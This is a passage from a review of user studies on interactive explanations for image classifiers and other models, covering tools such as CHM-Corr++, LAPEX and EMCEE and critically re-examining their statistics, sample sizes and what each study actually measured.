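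People rated counterfactuals worst for giving too much information, and 12 described them as overwhelming. Each mock-up had six menus, one per bird part, and each menu offered the original attribute and one alternative, so there were 64 possible birds. A single edit could change the photograph, the predicted species and several parts of the explanation at once. After two edits, 11 people struggled to tell which edit had caused which change.

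In 61 of the 72 trials with counterfactuals, participants worked out on their own to make one edit, look at the result and restore the original before trying another. This reduces the 64 birds to seven, the original and six variants. A scientist would isolate a cause the same way, and even people with no training in machine learning did it.

The same edits helped some people correct a misreading. The concept explanation was a bar chart of named concepts, with those absent from the bird crossed out. Sixteen people found the static chart confusing. Six of them used the edits to work out what it meant, for example by changing the colour of a part and watching the bars and crossed-out names change. Panigrahi's (2025) master's thesis on the same study, *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?*, breaks this result down by group and shows that all six were experienced birders. They may have found it easier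 to predict what an edit should do, but with six people in each group, the difference could be chance.

Twenty of the 24 participants said that counterfactuals helped them understand the model's reasoning in general, and 12 found them overwhelming, so at least eight held both opinions. But the ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the four versions. According to the thesis, participants rated the statement "It was difficult to understand why the model produced this explanation." This is about the explanation, and someone could understand where a heatmap came from and still be unable to predict what the model would do with another bird. The appendix of the conference paper instead lists a statement about how difficult the explanation was to read. Neither statement tests understanding, so the lack of a difference does not show that the controls failed to improve it.

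Panigrahi and colleagues advise designers to prevent users from making several edits at once, to keep the number of possible edits and results small enough to explore completely, and to start with a static view that makes sense to people who never touch the controls. The last two suggestions have little downside, but the first can hide effects that appear only in combination. Suppose a model predicts "blue jay" only when a bird has both a crest and a blue wing, and the original bird has neither. Adding only the crest or colouring only the wing would not change the prediction, so a user limited to one edit at a time would conclude that neither feature matters. A tool could show the single edits first and then offer combinations.

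Participants used the controls in 214 of 216 trials, but the instructions had asked them to. All the participants worked or studied at academic or research institutions. The choice of photographs also limits the conclusions, because the team used only photographs of birds that the classifier had identified correctly with more than 99% confidence, so participants could not encounter a wrong prediction. Like Kirchler and colleagues, Panigrahi and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, and they add that interaction could make misplaced trust worse.

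### Heatmaps on real objects

The overlays in the bird study helped people connect an explanation to parts of the photograph. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem by moving the heatmap from the image onto real objects. Users wear an augmented-reality headset, which shows the room through its cameras and adds virtual objects. Red points appear on the real objects that influence an object detector, a model that draws boxes around things and names them.

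The headset sends its camera images to a desktop computer that runs the detector YOLO. For one class at a time, such as a can of beans, the computer produces a heatmap with a method called LayerCAM, which combines each neuron's activation at each location with a gradient. This is much the same calculation as in SemanticLens, but it yields importance scores for places instead of features. The system then sends a virtual ray from the camera through each highlighted pixel and puts a red point where the ray meets a surface, according to the headset's depth measurements. In a simple camera model, the point's sideways position is:

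$X = \dfrac{(u - u_0)\, z}{f}$

Here *u* is the pixel's column, $u_0$ is the central column, *z* is the distance to the surface, and *f* is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 500, a pixel 100 columns right of the centre lands 20 cm to the right on a surface 1 metre away, and 40 cm on a wall 2 metres away. If a coarse heatmap extends slightly past the edge of a can, the extra points land on the wall behind it. From the front they still appear to be on the can, but a user who steps aside sees them in the wrong place.

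The system computes about four heatmaps per second. The red points fade after a few seconds to reduce clutter, but the system stores them. Users can later walk around the stored points and see arrows showing the direction from which the camera recorded each one. They can also record new training images on the spot and place labelled boxes around objects so the system can count the detector's errors.

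In a first study, six people with AI experience inspected a detector for television remotes on a cluttered desk and a detector for groceries in a pantry. They liked moving around the objects. One noticed that the detector responded to a poster on the wall and at first thought the poster was a deliberate trap. Most did not want a language model to add written explanations, because they expected clutter or invented reasons. Some found the interface confusing and thought it had too many buttons, so the team simplified it.

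The second study had 16 new participants, all with at least basic familiarity with AI. They investigated a detector's behaviour once with points on real objects and once with heatmaps on recorded photographs. The team balanced the order of the two conditions and alternated between a can of beans and a can of salt.

| Measure | Points on real objects | Recorded photographs | Significant difference |
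|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (higher means more work) | 8.02 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Usability (out of 100) | 74.83 | 78.67 | No |
| Trust | 3.59 | 3.72 | No |
| People who preferred it | 13 | 3 | Yes |

Participants also rated the augmented-reality version about one standard deviation more engaging, but not more practical. Among the individual parts of the workload questionnaire, only effort differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and it was higher for the augmented-reality version.

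Novelty could explain some of the preference. Stanescu and colleagues suggest the opposite, because people with more experience of augmented reality found the system easier to use and less demanding. However, novelty would be more likely to affect how engaging people found the system. The team found no significant relationship between experience and engagement, but a sample of 16 could easily miss one.

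The comparison also doesn't show which features of the augmented-reality version people liked. That version was live, let them choose their viewpoint and had extra functions, whereas the other showed recorded pictures. A live heatmap on a tablet would also offer a live view and a choice of viewpoint, without placing anything in the room. The paper describes the photographs as the conventional desktop method, but participants viewed them through the headset. This kept the equipment the same, though a normal screen might have been more comfortable and widened the difference in workload.

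People drew specific conclusions about the detectors. One decided that the salt detector responded mainly to size and round shape, because every round object attracted some points. Another thought that the beans detector mistook a can of dog food for beans because of its label. Both ideas are plausible, and the users could have tested them by bringing in a square box of salt or covering the dog food label. The study did not check whether people's conclusions were correct, so it can't show that walking around the objects improved their understanding of the detectors.

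### Morphing one image into another

*From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to explore a classifier and, unlike the augmented-reality study, scores people's answers. It presents LAPEX, a tool for simple classifiers of handwritten digits or clothes. LAPEX shows the training images as dots on a map and uses a second network to generate images for the gaps between them. Users pick two places on the map and move a slider, and the tool gradually turns one image into the other while the classifier labels each step.

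Sixteen people with a computer science background used LAPEX and a static map without generated images. On explaining how to change an image so that the classifier would label it differently, such as turning a 7 into a 9, they averaged 63% with the static map and 90% with LAPEX. The difference was significant, but the study was too small to estimate the size of the difference reliably. LAPEX's slider also displays something close to the answer to this task. Scores did not differ significantly on tasks about the boundary between two classes or about which classes are most alike.

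LAPEX also misled people. In one task, participants ranked three areas of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there. One area contained no real images, but with LAPEX, nine participants moved it up their ranking, above an area with real data, because the generated images there looked clear and the classifier labelled them confidently. A written notice in the tooltips that the images were generated was not enough to prevent this. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images visibly and showing how far they are from real ones.

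### What the studies counted as success

Across very different tools, people tried to isolate causes by editing one bird part at a time or switching off a suspected feature. Besides understanding the explanations, they had to learn how the controls worked, and often did not. Most users of SemanticLens misunderstood its slider, and one participant in the first augmented-reality study said they would have been lost without the introduction. A control added to clarify an explanation may therefore need explaining itself.

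In the augmented-reality study, average trust stayed about the same after interaction, although individuals' trust changed in both directions. In the interviews, some people said they trusted the detector more because they now knew its limits, while another trusted it less after discovering more problems. Either reaction can be reasonable, depending on how reliable the detector is. Interaction can also raise trust for a bad reason, as it did for the nine people who came to trust the empty area of the LAPEX map.

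None of the studies measured whether people made better decisions. The table shows what each one recorded instead and whether participants had to deal with model errors.

| Study | Errors by the model | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Labarta and colleagues | In every task, with the correct label on screen | Whether participants changed the output to the correct label, and how they reasoned |
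| Panigrahi and colleagues | None in the original photographs | Ratings, rankings, remarks and use of the controls |
| Stanescu and colleagues | Confusions between similar objects, which participants could see for themselves | Workload, usability, engagement, trust and preference |
| Vanbrabant and colleagues | Some visible on the map | Answers to questions about the classifier, confidence and trust |

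By contrast, a doctor or birder who uses a model's advice doesn't know the correct label and must decide whether to accept the model's answer or overrule it. Studies can't test whether SemanticLens would alert people to CLIP's error if participants already know about it, or detect overreliance if participants see only correct predictions. The 90% score in LAPEX comes closest to an objective result, but it measures whether people can describe what would change a label, which they could do perfectly without knowing whether the label is right.

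To test whether interactive explanations improve decisions, a study would need a model that is sometimes wrong, participants who don't know which cases it gets wrong, and a comparison with the same explanations in static form. It would also need to count how often participants reject correct answers. Otherwise, a tool that teaches users to look for faults, as SemanticLens does, might appear to help only because users overrule the model more often.

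## Controlled experiments: letting users redirect the model's attention

A birder who thinks a classifier has mistaken a shadow for a wing bar might want it to classify the bird from the head alone. Some tools allow this by running the model again with the parts of the picture that the user marks. Only a few experiments have measured whether such control helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Participants in these experiments had to judge outputs without knowing the correct answer, unlike those in the SemanticLens study. Panigrahi and colleagues note that most interactive tools let users explore whole datasets or a model's inner workings, not the explanation of a single image.

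### Drawing an attention map

In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues asked 90 people to predict whether a model would answer questions about photographs correctly. The model's 2017 design is much simpler than LLaVA's. It turns the photograph into a 14 by 14 feature map with 2,048 numbers per location, and the question into a list of 512 numbers. It computes an attention map from both, uses the map to weight the image features, and picks one of 3,000 possible answers.

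In one version of the experiment, participants could draw their own attention map. The model multiplied the drawing into the feature map and answered again:

$F'_{ijk} = m_{ij} \, F_{ijk}$

Here $F_{ijk}$ is the activation of neuron *k* at row *i* and column *j*, and $m_{ij}$ is the drawing's strength there. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 at both a skateboard and the wall behind it. If the user paints the skateboard at strength 1 and leaves the wall at 0.1, the activations become 4 and 0.4, so the wall has much less influence on the new answer. Ulrich and Fong's search tool also multiplies features by a mask, but only to find similar regions. The drawing does not change the numbers that encode the question, so a model that answers "yellow" because the question contains the word "banana" may give the same answer wherever the user draws.

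Alipour and colleagues divided the participants into six groups of 15. In each trial, people saw a photograph and a question, predicted whether the model would be right, and rated their confidence. They then saw the correct answer and the model's five most probable answers. The team left out yes/no and counting questions. Sessions lasted up to an hour, and people did as many trials as they could, so groups with more to look at completed fewer trials.

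| Group | Explanation before the prediction | Trials | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 4,124 | 275 |
| Attention map | The model's attention map | 1,826 | 122 |
| Attention editing | The model's attention map, with a chance to redraw it afterwards | 1,021 | 68 |
| Semantic | Boxes around objects, a diagram of their relations, and text | 1,261 | 84 |
| Object attention | Highlighted outlines of whole objects | 1,435 | 96 |
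| All | All kinds of explanation | 846 | 56 |

All five groups with explanations predicted the model's correctness better than the control group. The difference was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). An explanation that shows the model attending to the wrong object gives people a reason to expect a mistake, and they may need little help when the model is right.

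The attention-editing group was more confident in its predictions than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate. The group that saw everything did no better than the others. In interviews, some of its members said they had too much information, and some were confused when explanations conflicted.

The p-values are probably too small. The team used a chi-squared test, which treats the 10,513 trials as independent, but they came from only 90 people. Someone who is good at spotting the model's mistakes will be good at it in trial after trial, so a second trial from the same person tells us less than a trial from someone new. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials a sample is worth:

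$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

Here *n* is the number of trials, *m* is the number per person, and *ρ* measures how similar one person's trials are. If *ρ* were 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, the control group's 4,124 trials would provide about as much information as 280 independent trials, and the attention-editing group's 1,021 about as much as 235. The effect of explanations on wrong answers might remain after such a correction, but small differences between groups of 15 people are much less certain.

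The order of events also limits what the result shows about editing. Participants made their main prediction from the model's own attention map, learned whether the model was right, and only then drew a new map. Editing could therefore improve their main predictions only on later questions, by teaching them how the model behaves. After drawing, they predicted whether the new answer would be right, and they became much better at this during the session. No other group made this second prediction, so there is nothing to compare the improvement with. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of editing per question might help more than one.

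Before making their prediction, participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. People who gave higher ratings were better at predicting the model's correctness when it was right, but worse when it was wrong. An explanation that seems helpful may simply make the model look competent, which misleads people when the model is wrong.

### How CHM-Corr identifies a bird

The most direct test of editing attention before a decision uses a bird classifier called CHM-Corr. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, designed it to identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. It works in four steps:

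1. It compares the embedding of the whole photograph with those of about 6,000 training photographs of 200 species, and keeps the 50 most similar.
2. It divides the photograph into 7 by 7 patches. For each of these 49 patches, a second network finds the corresponding patch in each of the 50 candidates, for example the beak that matches a beak.
3. It selects the patches that seem most important and adds up the similarities of the five best-matching pairs. This sum is the candidate's new score.
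4. It ranks the 50 candidates by this score and lets the top 20 vote. If 12 of them show summer tanagers and 8 show cardinals, the prediction is "summer tanager" with a confidence of 60%.

The score for a photograph *Q* and a candidate *G* is

$s(Q, G) = \sum_{p \in T} \cos(q_p, g_p)$

where *T* contains the five best pairs, $q_p$ is the embedding of a patch in *Q*, and $g_p$ is the embedding of the corresponding patch in *G*. The explanation shows up to five training photographs of the predicted species with the matching patches marked. These patches determined the ranking, so the explanation shows part of the actual computation and is not a later reconstruction of it.

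Even without interaction, these explanations helped people judge bird identifications. In the 2022 study, about 60 people per method decided whether identifications were right. They were correct 69.7% of the time with CHM-Corr's explanations and 65.5% with an ordinary classifier without explanations. The gain came from people rejecting more of the wrong identifications (53% against 41%); they accepted slightly fewer of the right ones (86% against 90%). With photographs of everyday objects, people did best with the ordinary classifier and no explanation, at 81.6% against 77.2% for CHM-Corr. People saw a different set of photographs and mistakes with each method, which could account for part of these differences.

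### Choosing the patches in CHM-Corr++

*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) introduces CHM-Corr++, an interactive version of the classifier. The user clicks squares of the 7 by 7 grid, and the classifier uses those patches in step 3 instead of choosing its own. It then shows a new prediction with new matching photographs, and the user can try again. In one example, the classifier labels a cardinal "summer tanager" when it uses only patches on the body. When the user adds the beak, the label changes to "cardinal".

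Participants had to accept or reject the classifier's original prediction. One version showed the static explanation, and the other also let them choose patches. The photographs came from a pool of 600, half of which the classifier had identified correctly, so guessing would succeed half the time. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students, were experts in machine learning but not in birds. They made 1,400 decisions in 70 sets of 20, with 28 sets using the static version and 42 the interactive one. With the interactive version, people tried about two new selections per photograph.

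| Original prediction | Decision accuracy, static | Decision accuracy, interactive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

Choosing patches made a difference of only 0.9 percentage points, which was far from significant (p = 0.749). People accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions with both versions, so overreliance was common and interaction did not reduce it.

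But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they vary, was 12.36 points for the 28 static sets and 10.42 for the 42 interactive ones. If the sets were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be

$1.96 \times \sqrt{\dfrac{12.36^2}{28} + \dfrac{10.42^2}{42}} \approx 5.6$

The true effect could therefore lie anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6. For wrong predictions alone, the margin of error is more than 8 points. These figures are rough because 18 people produced all 70 sets, and sets by the same person are not independent. With scores this variable, an experiment would need about 220 independent sets per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 points. So the result is evidence against a large benefit, but the experiment was too small to show whether there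 is a modest one.

The even mix of right and wrong predictions also makes people's help look more valuable than it would be in ordinary use. CHM-Corr correctly identifies about 83.3% of the birds in its standard test. If people accepted right predictions and rejected wrong ones at the same rates there as in the experiment, they would make the correct decision about 81% of the time with the static version and 82% with the interactive one. Someone who accepted every prediction would be correct 83.3% of the time. People might behave differently if they saw fewer mistakes, but on these figures, checking every prediction isn't worthwhile with either version.

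In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tested a simpler way to divide the work between people and the classifier. They accepted the classifier's prediction when its confidence was high and had people judge only the rest. Without any interactive controls, this raised accuracy from 85.5% for the classifier alone to 86.3% on birds, and from 85.4% to 87.9% on everyday objects.

### When a prediction survives an edit

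Users of CHM-Corr++ may reason that a prediction is probably right if it stays the same when they change the patches. Whether this makes sense depends on how often wrong predictions stay the same too. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a surviving prediction is right:

$P(\text{right} \mid \text{survives}) = \dfrac{P(\text{right})\, s_R}{P(\text{right})\, s_R + P(\text{wrong})\, s_W}$

Here $s_R$ is the share of right predictions that do not change after an edit, and $s_W$ is the corresponding share of wrong predictions. The table below uses invented numbers for 50 right and 50 wrong predictions.

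| Right predictions that survive | Wrong predictions that survive | Chance that a survivor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40/60 = 67% |
| 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40/80 = 50% |
| 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 30/70 = 43% |

In the first row, survival is moderate evidence that a prediction is right. In the second, it is no evidence either way, even though most right predictions survive. In the third, it is a reason to doubt the prediction. A user who sees a prediction survive several edits cannot tell which row applies without knowing how the classifier behaves on many other photographs. Survival also depends on the choice of edits, since almost any prediction will survive if the user selects much the same patches as the classifier had.

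Nguyen and colleagues also report how accurate people's decisions were after each outcome of an edit. The last column follows from these figures.

| Original prediction | After the edits | Correct decisions | Share who accepted the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% | 91% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong species | 75.21% | 75% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% | 47% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong species | 62.11% | 38% |
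| Wrong | Changed to the right species | 65.43% | 35% |

People were more likely to accept predictions that survived, whether these were right or wrong. They therefore made better decisions about right predictions that survived and worse decisions about wrong ones, which helps explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. These results do not prove that survival itself persuaded people, because a clear photograph may be both more likely to keep its label and easier to judge.

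Combining the two tables of results gives an estimate of how informative it was that a prediction stayed unchanged. People correctly judged 86.79% of right predictions overall, 90.80% of those that stayed unchanged and 75.21% of those that changed, so about 74% of right predictions must have stayed unchanged. The same calculation for wrong predictions gives a range of 28% to 47%, because the split between the last two rows is unknown. If right and wrong predictions were equally common, an unchanged prediction would then be right about 61% to 72% of the time.

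So whether a prediction survived was some evidence of whether it was correct. But someone who accepted every surviving prediction and rejected every changed one would have been correct between 64% and 73% of the time, at best about the same as people with the static version. To do better, people would have had to combine this evidence with what they saw in the photographs and know how much weight to give it.

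### Why choosing patches may not have helped

One explanation Nguyen and colleagues offer for their result is that the birds in these photographs are large, centred and clearly visible, so the classifier's own attention is usually good enough. They expect redirecting attention to help more in cluttered scenes where a classifier has trouble finding the relevant part.

The other is that the classifier often cannot find the right species whatever the user selects. The user's patches only affect how it ranks the 50 candidates from step 1, and these may not include the right species. In one example, a photograph of a chipping sparrow is first labeled "Baird sparrow", then clay-colored, vesper and savannah sparrow as the user tries different patches. Nguyen and colleagues say that this leaves users unable to decide, but users only had to accept or reject the first label, and a prediction that keeps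 changing is a good reason to reject it. Users seem to have made limited use of this, since they still accepted 38% of the wrong predictions that changed to another wrong species.

An experiment in the 2022 paper suggests a further reason. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier's automatic choice of patches with patches on five body parts that bird guides recommend, such as the beak and tail. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to about 81.5%. With 10 or 15 body parts, it was about 82.3%. The patches people would naturally choose may therefore not be the best ones for the classifier. An edit can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one case, a user's selection changed the classifier's answer from Rufous hummingbird, which was correct, to Anna hummingbird. Someone who doesn't know either species couldn't tell this from a successful correction.

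### Correcting concepts instead of regions

Users can correct what a model has recognised instead of where it looks. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with concept bottleneck models. Such a model gives each named concept a value between 0 and 1, then computes its output from these values alone. A slider for each concept lets the user change its value and see the new output at once.

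In one experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged 10 photographs of skin conditions with advice from a model that was correct on 70% of them. Seven participants used the sliders, making 93 adjustments, only 14 of which changed the model's answer. Those who used the sliders were correct 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to use the sliders, so even a larger difference could have come from differences between the two groups rather than from the sliders.

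In the other experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves based on concepts such as the total value of the player's cards.

The explanations players saw depended on their group, but players again chose whether to use the sliders. Seeing the concepts improved accuracy compared with seeing only the suggested move (p = 0.042), but changing the concepts brought no significant further gain.

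Furby and colleagues also found that players agreed with the model more often when they had changed its concepts than when they had not (86.7% of moves versus 77.1%), and saw this as a possible sign of overreliance. But they counted agreement with any answer the model gave, before or after a change, so a player who changed the concepts had more answers to agree with. Agreement with the model's first answer was almost the same whether players changed the concepts (76.7%) or not (77.1%). Players may have adjusted the model until it suggested the move they already preferred.

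The changes often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's output more accurate, because the model weighs concepts differently than people do. The body-part experiment with CHM-Corr also suggests that corrections that make sense to people may not help a model that has learned to use its inputs differently.

### What-if editing without images

Much larger experiments have tested interactive explanations on tasks without images. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) recruited 1,296 people for each of three tasks. In two, people predicted from a short profile whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography.

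The static explanation coloured the features or words that mattered most to a simple model. The interactive one let people change a defendant's age, race or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. It also listed the weight of every feature. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of six versions, which differed in whether they gave static, interactive or no help during training and during the actual decisions.

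The team also included cases unlike those in the model's training data, where they expected people to be better at noticing that a learned pattern no longer applies. In one task, they trained the model only on defendants aged 25 or over and tested it on younger ones as well. Its accuracy was 68% for the older group and 55% for the younger.

Interactive explanations did not improve decision accuracy over static ones in any task, for familiar or unfamiliar cases, and did not reduce overreliance. With 216 people per version, the experiment had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the versions. Its null result is therefore far more informative than the one for CHM-Corr++, though the tasks were different. The participants were online workers, not judges, and the defendant tasks left little room for improvement because even the model was often wrong.

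People nevertheless found the interactive help more useful than the static help in both defendant tasks, just as many users in the observational studies preferred interactive displays. Participants in the interactive versions took 12 minutes, while the others took 7.

The interactive versions may also have strengthened people's biases. When asked which features had influenced them most, people who had used the controls were more likely to name age in one defendant task, and race and sex in the other. In the first task, they were less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three features most closely related to the outcome. Liu and colleagues call this finding preliminary. Race was among the three features most closely related to the outcome in the second task, so naming it could reflect the data as well as prejudice.

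In a pilot study with 15 people, some tried the controls only when prompted, and others used them excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The team added a video and a reminder before the main experiment. They also suggest that future tools could propose informative edits. Such suggestions would also help users of Yun's painting tool, who have to guess which part of a photograph to cover.

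Letting people edit explanations involves a similar trade-off. *Editable XAI* (2026) compares decision-rule explanations that people could only read, could edit freely, or could edit together with the AI. Free editing brought the rules closest to people's own views but lowered performance. The read-only version performed best but did not incorporate what people knew. Shared editing came close to the read-only version's accuracy while keeping the rules nearer to people's own. Participants preferred the editable versions for understanding the model.

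### Simulated participants

An experiment large enough to detect a gain of a few points is expensive, so researchers have asked whether AI models could replace human participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five earlier studies to 14 multimodal models, nine from OpenAI and Anthropic and five with public weights. The tasks were improving a diabetes classifier, learning an unknown rule, predicting incomes with AI advice, rating advice to rejected loan applicants, and rating film recommendations.

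The researchers expected the models' scores to rank the explanations in the same order as people's scores, but not to match those scores. If people did best with explanation A, then B, then C, the models should too. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average over all models and studies was 0.65.

This is encouraging but easy to overrate. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, which can be ordered in six ways. Three of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a model that ordered the conditions at random would reach that value half the time. The average correlations for these three studies were between 0.57 and 0.71. Fourteen models doing this well are unlikely to be guessing, but they have probably learned from much of the same text, so they are not 14 independent tests.

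Small differences are the hardest to reproduce. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with two explanations, and $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ the errors in a model's simulation of them. The model is certain to get the order right if

$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$

A model that scores 10 points too high with both explanations still ranks them correctly, because the errors cancel. But the static and interactive versions of CHM-Corr++ differed by only 0.9 points, so a model that scored 10 points too high with the interactive version and 12 too high with the static one would reverse them. Kenny and colleagues found that models agreed with people more often when the difference between two conditions was larger. Simulations are therefore least reliable when the difference is small, which is also when a human experiment needs the most participants.

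None of the five studies involved explanations of image classifications or editing a model's attention. Such tasks could bring a further problem, which the team encountered when it tried a task with biographies like those used by Liu and colleagues. The models identified the professions so well on their own that explanations could hardly help them, and the team left the task out of its main analysis. Similarly, a model that can already identify the bird in a photograph would be a poor substitute for a person who has to rely on the explanation.

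Interactive explanations also require users to learn from one attempt to the next. The models' five successive attempts at the diabetes task give some idea of how well they do this. In a sample of 420 fourth attempts, an AI reviewer found that the models misused the results of earlier attempts in 16% and contradicted the numbers or rules they had been given in 21%. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to supplement tests with people, not replace them, for example to choose which designs to try in a pilot study.

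## Controlled experiments: conversation, text and charts

Users need to be able to read the display before they can usefully redraw an attention map or choose patches. Those who can't may want to ask what the colours mean, or to see a sentence or a second chart beside the heatmap. Researchers have tested both kinds of help, though only some of the experiments use images.

### Asking an expert about a heatmap

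In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) measured what good answers can achieve. Sixty people typed questions about a heatmap into what they believed was an automatic system, but human experts wrote the replies. A control group studied the same kind of heatmap alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

Participants took the same test before and after. It showed five photographs, each with heatmaps for three classifiers that had given it the same label. Participants chose the classifier they expected to be most accurate on new images, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The heatmaps came from either LIME or Grad-CAM. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one photograph and highlights the regions with the most weight in that model. Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients.

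After the conversations, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% with LIME and from 82% to 92% with Grad-CAM. In the control group, it hardly changed, from 37% to 40% with LIME and from 81% to 79% with Grad-CAM. Good expert answers therefore helped people use a heatmap, but few users can consult an expert.

### How EMCEE learns to answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the experts with EMCEE, a version of LLaVA-1.5 that they trained to discuss heatmaps. The only real conversations available were the 60 from the earlier experiment, too few for training, so the team had LLaVA generate more. Each round of training has three steps:

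1. LLaVA receives a photograph, the classifier's label, a heatmap and a short description of the method behind the heatmap. From such prompts it generates 2,000 conversations between a user and an assistant.
2. A filter removes the answers that it classifies as false.
3. The team trains LLaVA on the remaining conversations, and the new version starts the next round.

The team ran five rounds of 500 conversations for each of four methods: LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Integrated Gradients tracks how the output changes between a blank image and the photograph. SHAP colours pixels red if they raise the probability of the label and blue if they lower it.

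Models that learn from their own output tend to become repetitive. To counter this, the team lowered the probability of words that had already appeared in the round's conversations:

$p_i = \dfrac{\exp\left(z_i / (T + \theta u_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(z_j / (T + \theta u_j)\right)}$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for word *i*, and $u_i$ is 1 if the word has appeared before and 0 if not. The team set *T* to 1.2 and *θ* to 1.1. If two words have a raw score of 4.6, the repeated word's score becomes 4.6/2.3 = 2 and the new word's becomes 4.6/1.2 = 3.83, so the new word is about six times as likely.

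The filter is a small language model trained on 1,500 statements about machine learning and explanation methods. Half of them were false, such as the claim that LIME can only explain models designed to work with it. The filter classified 79.5% of new statements correctly. If 30 of every 100 generated answers were false and the filter was equally accurate on true and false answers, it would keep about 56 true answers and 6 false ones, so about a tenth of the training answers would still be wrong. The filter still helped, because EMCEE's answers shared less wording with the experts' answers without it.

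### The EMCEE trial

Zhang and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, one talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and one read about the heatmaps alone for 15 minutes. Each group was split across the four methods, so each row of the table covers only five people. Participants rated their own understanding and trust from 1 to 7, where trust meant trust in the heatmap method, not the classifier.

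| Method | Group | Right classifier chosen, before → after | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | EMCEE | 36% → 52% | 4.20 → 5.20 | 4.20 → 4.85 |
| LIME | LLaVA-1.5 | 36% → 44% | 4.00 → 4.80 | 4.10 → 4.30 |
| LIME | Reading | 36% → 32% | 4.60 → 4.40 | 4.05 → 3.95 |
| Grad-CAM | EMCEE | 80% → 92% | 4.00 → 5.40 | 4.15 → 5.25 |
| Grad-CAM | LLaVA-1.5 | 76% → 84% | 4.00 → 4.80 | 4.40 → 5.00 |
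| Grad-CAM | Reading | 80% → 84% | 4.00 → 4.00 | 4.30 → 4.40 |
| Integrated Gradients | EMCEE | 20% → 44% | 3.60 → 4.60 | 3.85 → 4.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | LLaVA-1.5 | 24% → 28% | 3.80 → 4.00 | 3.85 → 3.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | Reading | 20% → 24% | 3.80 → 4.00 | 3.65 → 3.65 |
| SHAP | EMCEE | 48% → 80% | 3.80 → 5.60 | 4.20 → 5.30 |
| SHAP | LLaVA-1.5 | 48% → 60% | 3.80 → 5.20 | 4.20 → 4.60 |
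| SHAP | Reading | 44% → 48% | 4.20 → 4.00 | 4.20 → 4.30 |

Averaged over the four methods, correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with LLaVA-1.5 and from 45% to 47% with reading. The three groups improved by significantly different amounts (p = 0.007), but that test does not show whether EMCEE and LLaVA-1.5 differ from each other. Results for a single method are much less certain because they rest on few choices. With SHAP, for example, the rise from 48% to 80% is a rise from 12 correct choices out of 25 to 20.

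The significance tests for understanding and trust are unreliable. The paper reports them as F(1,116), which would require about 120 participants, and the value for trust, 43.7, is the same as the one reported for the 2023 experiment. The averages still favour EMCEE for every method, but these tests can't show how likely such differences are to arise by chance.

The choice of photographs also limits the result. The team selected cases in which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible heatmaps, covering several distinctive parts of the animal and little background. Someone who learned to look for such heatmaps would do well on the test, but the same rule would mislead them with ordinary photographs when an accurate classifier has a strange heatmap, as can happen. Zhang and colleagues say they wanted to test whether people can read informative heatmaps, not whether heatmaps are usually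 informative. Because the photographs were selected this way, the trial also can't show whether the heatmap methods deserved the extra trust.

### Fluent answers and what the classifier did

EMCEE has no access to the classifier. If a user asks why the classifier labelled a photograph "leopard", EMCEE might reply that Grad-CAM highlights the most important regions and that the red area covers the spotted coat. Both statements could be true even if the classifier relied on the animal's outline. The main objection to such systems is that a fluent answer can describe an explanation method correctly without explaining what the model did with this photograph. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output.

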